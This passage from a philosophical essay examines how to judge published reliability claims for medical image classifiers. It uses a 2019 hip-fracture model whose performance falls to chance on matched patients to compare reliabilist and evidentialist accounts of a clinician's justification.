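Grote and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell spurious relationships from meaningful ones, because we rarely know all the causes at work. They suggest that defining reliability in terms of a model's purpose may help. This would be sensible for a developer, who has to decide which cues to remove. Once the developer has decided that the model should detect pneumonia at any hospital, it is a fact that the marker is a poor cue.

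Whether a cue counts as spurious depends on the model's purpose, which gives a reliabilist a reason to leave the word "spurious" out of the theory of justification. Suppose the marker model's maker said it had only ever meant to detect markers. The marker would then be an intended cue, so the model would no longer be a Clever Hans by the survey's definition. But a doctor at hospital B who took "pneumonia" on the screen to mean that her patient had pneumonia would still be wrong 360 times out of 420.

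## Judging a published reliability claim

Journal readers can't paint markers out of a classifier's films or test it at another hospital. They usually have one main performance figure and a description of the test behind it, and must judge which beliefs the figure supports. We can practise on a real model that its makers tested on several classes of patient.

### A hip fracture model from 2019

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a classifier to find fractures on hip X-rays. Some of the team had compared pneumonia networks across three hospital systems a year earlier. The team wanted to compare many models quickly rather than build the best one, so they started from Inception-v3 and shrank every film to 299 × 299 pixels. Their results describe this 2019 model rather than what fracture programs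 can do today.

The Mount Sinai Health System in New York took the films between 2008 and 2016. The researchers trained the model on 17,587 films and tested it on 5,970 films of other patients. Radiologists had reported a fracture in 207 of the test films (about 3.5%).

They also trained models of the same kind to predict 19 other facts from the films, and all 19 did better than chance. The films revealed the model of the X-ray machine perfectly, and to some extent whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. Most of the 19 facts were themselves associated with fracture, so the fracture model had many possible shortcuts.

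### What the area under the curve measures

The fracture model gives each film a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as "fracture". At each threshold, the model detects some share of the fractures and gives false alarms on some share of the other films. If we plot one share against the other for every threshold, we get a curve, and the AUC is the area under it. This area equals the ranking probability that we used for the pneumonia networks, with a tie counted as half:

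AUC = P(fracture film scores higher) + ½ P(equal scores).

The marker model gives only two scores, one for films with the marker and one for films without it. At hospital A, a film with pneumonia scores higher than a film without pneumonia in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of pairs and ties in 9.5%, so the AUC is 0.95. At hospital B, the AUC is 0.60.

Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula for AUC. When Badgeley and colleagues tested the fracture model on a random selection in which half the films had fractures, its AUC was 0.77, almost the same as the 0.78 on all the test films.

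But a reliabilist needs to know what share of beliefs are true, and doctors form beliefs about single films rather than pairs. Suppose that at some threshold the model detects 70% of the fractures and gives false alarms on 30% of the other films, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.78 allows. Of the 5,970 test films, it would flag 145 with a fracture and 1,729 without, so a "fracture" output would be right about 8% of the time.

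### Matching the patients

To test whether the model detected fractures or only facts associated with them, the researchers compared patients who were alike in those facts. They matched each test film with a fracture to the most similar film without one, using each film only once. They measured similarity by Gower's method, which scales the difference in each variable to between 0 and 1 and averages the results. This method resembles the measure Buijsman mentions but compares recorded facts about patients instead of pixels.

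| Test films | Number | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All test films | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Fractures and randomly chosen others | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Matched for age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 416 | 0.67 |
| Matched for these traits and for hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

The hospital variables include the X-ray machine, the department and the priority of the order. The 95% confidence interval for the last figure is 0.46 to 0.58, so the model's performance is consistent with chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 411 films came from only 186 patients.

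Matching doesn't lower every model's score. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on an earlier hip fracture model by William Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 on both randomly chosen and fully matched films. Gale's model first found the hip joint and then examined that region at a much higher resolution. It was also trained on twice as many films, all from emergency patients. However, the Adelaide data included fewer variables to match on, so the test was easier.

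### From the belief to the cues

We can now judge the 0.78 by making the choices in order, starting with the belief it is supposed to support, which is the doctor's belief that the patient has broken her hip. The researchers didn't have a definitive diagnosis for each patient, so they had a program read the radiologists' reports. It recorded a fracture if the report described an acute one anywhere on the film, and no fracture if the report mentioned none. X-rays miss some hip fractures, which is why guidelines recommend an MRI scan when the film looks normal but doctors still strongly suspect a break. The 0.78 therefore measures how well the scores agree with radiologists' reports, and the test counts a patient whose fracture didn't show on the film as having no fracture.

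The process also needs a fuller description than "deep learning". Inception-v3 turned each film into 2,048 numbers, the researchers condensed these to ten, and a simple formula converted the ten into a score. Which X-ray machine was used was the best predictor of eight of the first ten condensed numbers. This alone gives a reader reason to doubt that the score depends much on a thin crack in a bone.

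The range is easier to identify. The test films came from the same hospital system and years as the training films, so the 0.78 is like the marker model's figure for hospital A. Hospitals differ a good deal in whom they X-ray. For example, about 4% of films from Mount Sinai's emergency patients showed a fracture, a third of the rate in Adelaide.

We should also ask which patients each figure leaves out. Full matching discards almost all of the 5,763 test films without a fracture. The patients who remain have an average age of 74, compared with 61 across all the test films, and 40% of the remaining films come from patients who reported a recent fall, compared with 19% of all the films.

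Finally, matching can remove only cues that somebody recorded. Suppose we pair hospital A's pneumonia films with healthy films that have the same marker status. Only 25 healthy films carry the marker and only 25 pneumonia films lack it, so we get 50 pairs. The marker model classifies 50 of these 100 films correctly, and the lung model classifies 90 correctly if its errors are unrelated to the marker. Matching thus exposes the marker model with hospital A's own films, which multicalibration could not do, but only if somebody recorded which films carry the marker. At Mount Sinai, the department was unknown for about a third of the films, so matching by department was imperfect.

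### Is the matched cohort the truer class?

It is tempting to call 0.52 the model's real performance and 0.78 an illusion. But no hospital has patients like the matched cohort, in which half the films show fractures and the other half come from similar people on similar machines. The unmatched patients are the ones who come through the door. They are also the cases that Alston's formula would pick out. If Mount Sinai had wanted to use the scores to decide which films a radiologist should read first, 0.78 would have been the right figure. (A better one was available without looking at the films, since a model that used only the hospital variables had an AUC of 0.89.)

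A radiologist who combines the score with what she knows about the patient needs a different figure. She already knows that the patient is 80 and fell this morning, and she wants to know what the score adds. Badgeley and colleagues similarly distinguish a program that works alone from one that advises a radiologist. A program that works alone can benefit from using facts about the patient and the hospital, whether or not anyone knows that it does. If it advises a radiologist, she may count the same facts twice. Testing on the matched cohort measures what the score adds for people who are alike in the recorded facts. Each class therefore suits a different way of forming beliefs, so choosing between the classes partly means choosing a process type.

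A model that used all the patient and hospital variables had an AUC of 0.87, and adding the film raised this to 0.91. The film therefore added something to the recorded facts, although the matched test found no sign of it. The interval for the matched test extends to 0.58, so a small contribution is compatible with both results.

The most useful test for another hospital considering buying the model would match patients on the hospital variables alone, so the hospital would need a different AUC from 0.78 or 0.52. Old age and falls are linked to hip fractures everywhere, but the link between fractures and a particular X-ray machine holds only at Mount Sinai. The researchers did not make a cohort matched only on the hospital variables, and we can't work out its AUC from the five they published.

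So the matched cohort is not a truer class than the others, but it is much better evidence about what the model can do. Someone who read only the 0.78 might conclude that the model recognises fractures, and the 0.52 is a strong reason to reject that conclusion.

### Writing the claim with its class

For this model, the claim could read: "Among films Mount Sinai took between 2008 and 2016 of patients not used in training, the model scored a film whose report mentions a fracture above one whose report does not in 78% of pairs, and in 52% when the films were matched for patient traits and hospital variables." The sentence is clumsy, but it would be hard to mistake for a claim about a different hospital or about one patient's chance of having a fracture.

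*A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* comes close to this standard. It describes a model that predicts future fractures from Swedish national registers, without X-rays or an examination. The researchers studied 3,542,647 adults aged 50 and over and tested the model on a group they had set aside. They report an AUC of 0.89 for fractures within one year and 0.85 within five. A reader can see the country, ages, period and kind of data, and can tell that the figures might not hold in another country.

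Several signs suggest that a claim does not name its class:

- The sentence is about the program ("detects hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78"), and no place, period or kind of patient follows.
- It gives an AUC without a threshold or a prevalence, so nobody can work out how often a positive output is right.
- Half the test cases have the disease, although it is rare in practice, and the claim still quotes an accuracy.
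- The cases with the disease came from a different source from the cases without it, as in the COVID-19 collections.
- All the test cases came from the hospital that supplied the training data, but the claim is about hospitals in general. A declared intended use doesn't fix this unless the test cases represent that use.
- Nobody recorded the machine, the department or the reason for the X-ray, so no one can match the patients. Badgeley and colleagues noted in 2019 that the largest public collections of medical images lacked such information.

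### An evidentialist reads the same claim

A reader who rejects reliabilism may think she can skip most of this. Evidentialism, which many philosophers consider reliabilism's main rival, holds that a belief is justified if the person's evidence supports it. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) made justification depend on whether a person's attitude fits the evidence she has at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it follows that two people with exactly the same evidence are justified in believing the same things.

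Suppose two clinicians at different hospitals have read that the fracture model's AUC is 0.78 and otherwise have the same evidence. An evidentialist would say they are equally justified in relying on its scores. A reliabilist may say that only one is justified, because the model's cues work at her hospital but not at the other. As Beddor notes, reliabilism makes justification depend partly on luck, which some philosophers find disconcerting. The evidentialist doesn't seem to need a reference class, since she asks only what each clinician's evidence supports.

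Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues she can't avoid the choice so easily. His main example is Sandra, a doctor judging whether Sam, a heart attack patient, is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a simple rule that she knows is more reliable than doctors' judgement. A patient is at high risk if his systolic blood pressure falls to 91 or below in the first 24 hours, or if he is over 62.5 years old and has an abnormally fast heartbeat. Any other patient is at low risk. The rule puts Sam at low risk, and Sandra believes it. Her belief is justified, apparently because she knows she used a reliable rule.

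But Sandra's process token belongs to many types, some of them unreliable. If the reliability of this rule helps to justify her belief, every theory of justification has to explain why the rule is the relevant type. Bishop uses the example of Paula to show the danger of choosing the wrong type. Paula spends an afternoon doing thousands of simple sums and then, from 4:55 to 5:00, forms absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends them by pointing out that nearly all the beliefs she formed between noon and five were true.

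Bishop considers four ways in which an opponent of reliabilism might answer:

1. The relevant type is the one the believer chose to use. But Paula chose hers too.
2. Sandra has a good inductive argument: most beliefs that come from the rule are true, so this one probably is. Paula can argue in the same way.
3. Sandra's evidence about Sam, such as his age and blood pressure, justifies her belief, and what she knows about the rule plays no part. But a doctor who relies on the rule may not have examined the rest of the evidence, and may rightly trust the rule more than herself.
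4. It is a basic principle that following certain methods, including Sandra's rule, justifies a belief. But nobody has stated the principle, and if someone did, reliabilists could use it to choose their types.

He concludes that either the generality problem has a solution or no theory of justification is plausible. He leaves open whether evidentialists can find a solution, but sees no reason to think their task is easier than the reliabilist's.

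An evidentialist has a good reply to Paula. Her total evidence includes that she spent the last five minutes daydreaming, and daydreams don't support predictions. Bishop could ask why the change from sums to daydreams matters when a change of pencil would not. If the evidentialist answers that daydreams are usually wrong about the future, she is relying on the success rate of a type. To avoid that, she has to say we can see directly that a wish is no evidence that it will come true. This is plausible for wishes, but it is much less plausible that we can see directly whether a fracture model's output is evidence of a fracture.

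Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, denies that Bishop's examples raise a generality problem for every theory, and argues that an evidentialist can account for them without facing one. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, also holds that evidentialism faces no parallel problem, while *Reliabilism and the Generality Problem* argues that if reliabilists owe a theory of relevant types, almost all their rivals do too. Conee's side has some merit, because evidentialism, unlike reliabilism, doesn't mention types. A known success rate is one piece of evidence among others, and there can be a fact about what all the evidence supports even if nobody can state a general rule for weighing it.

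Philosophers usually treat the related reference class problem as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the other leading interpretations also have the problem, including the subjectivist view that probabilities are degrees of belief. This matters to evidentialists because someone who says that the evidence makes a fracture 20% likely has to explain where the 20% comes from. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, argues that a doctor who calls her probability a degree of belief in the individual case still has to decide which objective considerations should guide it.

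### Two clinicians and one patient

To test these claims, imagine two clinicians who worked at Mount Sinai when the researchers were collecting films. All Dr Lee knows about the fracture model is that its AUC is 0.78 and that, at the chosen threshold, it flags 70% of films with fractures and 30% of the others. Dr Ortiz has read the whole paper. Their patient is an 80-year-old woman who fell this morning. Both doctors know that 20% of patients like her in age, symptoms, X-ray machine and priority have a fracture. The model flags her film.

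Dr Lee starts with odds of 1 to 4 and multiplies them by 70/30, which gives 7 to 12, or a probability of 37%. She has applied a rate for all hip patients to an old woman who has just fallen, and the rate may be different for patients like her. Because she has only one figure for the model, she doesn't seem to need to choose a reference class, as Conee would expect. But an evidentialist still has to say whether her evidence supports the multiplication or whether she should have hesitated, and either answer takes a position on which class her evidence is about.

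Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who reasons as Dr Lee does, by combining the score with the patient's traits as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for the traits alone and 0.86 for a model that learned from the traits and the film together. Many of the simulated doctor's estimates are too high, but the small drop in AUC would hardly show this, because an AUC depends only on the order of the estimates.

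Dr Ortiz knows that the score barely distinguishes patients who are alike in the recorded facts, so she stays close to 20%. The evidentialist can explain that, of the five figures, she should use 0.52 because it comes from the class that holds fixed most of what she already knows about the patient. This answer is principled and doesn't require naming a type of process. If she had known only the patient's traits and nothing about the machine or the priority, the same principle would have led her to 0.67, and she would have been right to give the score some weight.

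Dr Ortiz can't apply the principle without limit, though. She also knows the patient's name, the day of the week and that the hospital serviced the X-ray machine last month. Nobody has measured the model on patients who match in all these respects, so she has to decide which facts to ignore. The name is easy to ignore, but the servicing may not be, and Roth and Tolbert doubt that more data could settle the matter for one patient. Bishop is therefore right that anyone who relies on a published success rate has to judge which cases it covers, whatever theory of justification she holds. His argument doesn't extend to Smith's belief about the maple, which she forms without considering any success rate, and the evidentialist can still claim an advantage there.

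Reliabilism and evidentialism can give the same verdict on Dr Ortiz but different verdicts on Dr Lee. If Dr Lee makes the same estimate for 100 such patients with flagged films, she will expect about 37 fractures and find about 20. A reliabilist who judges reliability by patients like these will call her way of reaching the estimate unreliable. An evidentialist who accepts the multiplication will say that her 37% estimate was justified until she learned about the matched cohorts.
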